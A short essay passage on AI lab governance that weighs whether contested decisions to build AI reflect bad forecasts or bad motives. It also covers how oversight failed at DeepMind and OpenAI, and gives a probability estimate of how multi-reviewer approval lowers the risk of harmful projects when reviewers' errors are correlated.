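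One can often tell bad forecasts from bad motives by looking at several decisions together. Honest forecasters should err in both directions, sometimes missing good opportunities to build AI and sometimes taking bad ones. Motivated mistakes lean towards whatever brings money or influence. The alleged mistakes in the six cases lean heavily towards action, which fits Ngo's account. But all six cases are things people did, so the list could hardly include an opportunity that somebody wrongly turned down.

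Governance can fail even when people see the danger and want to act on it. DeepMind's founders had planned to stop before the most dangerous stage, but they gave up the legal power to do so when they sold the company. OpenAI's directors removed Altman but could not keep him out. The remedy is to give someone authority that survives a sale, a staff revolt or a rival's offer, as California and Delaware have partly tried to do with OpenAI's safety committee.

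Governance can also reduce the risk that at least one of 50 people considering a harmful project goes ahead. Suppose a project needed approval from at least two of three reviewers, each with a 5% chance of misjudging it. The chance that a harmful project gets through would fall to about 0.7%, and the chance that at least one of 50 does would fall from 92% to about 30%. This assumes that the reviewers err independently. Funders, founders and researchers in this field share houses, marry one another and read the same essays, so a second approval may add little protection.
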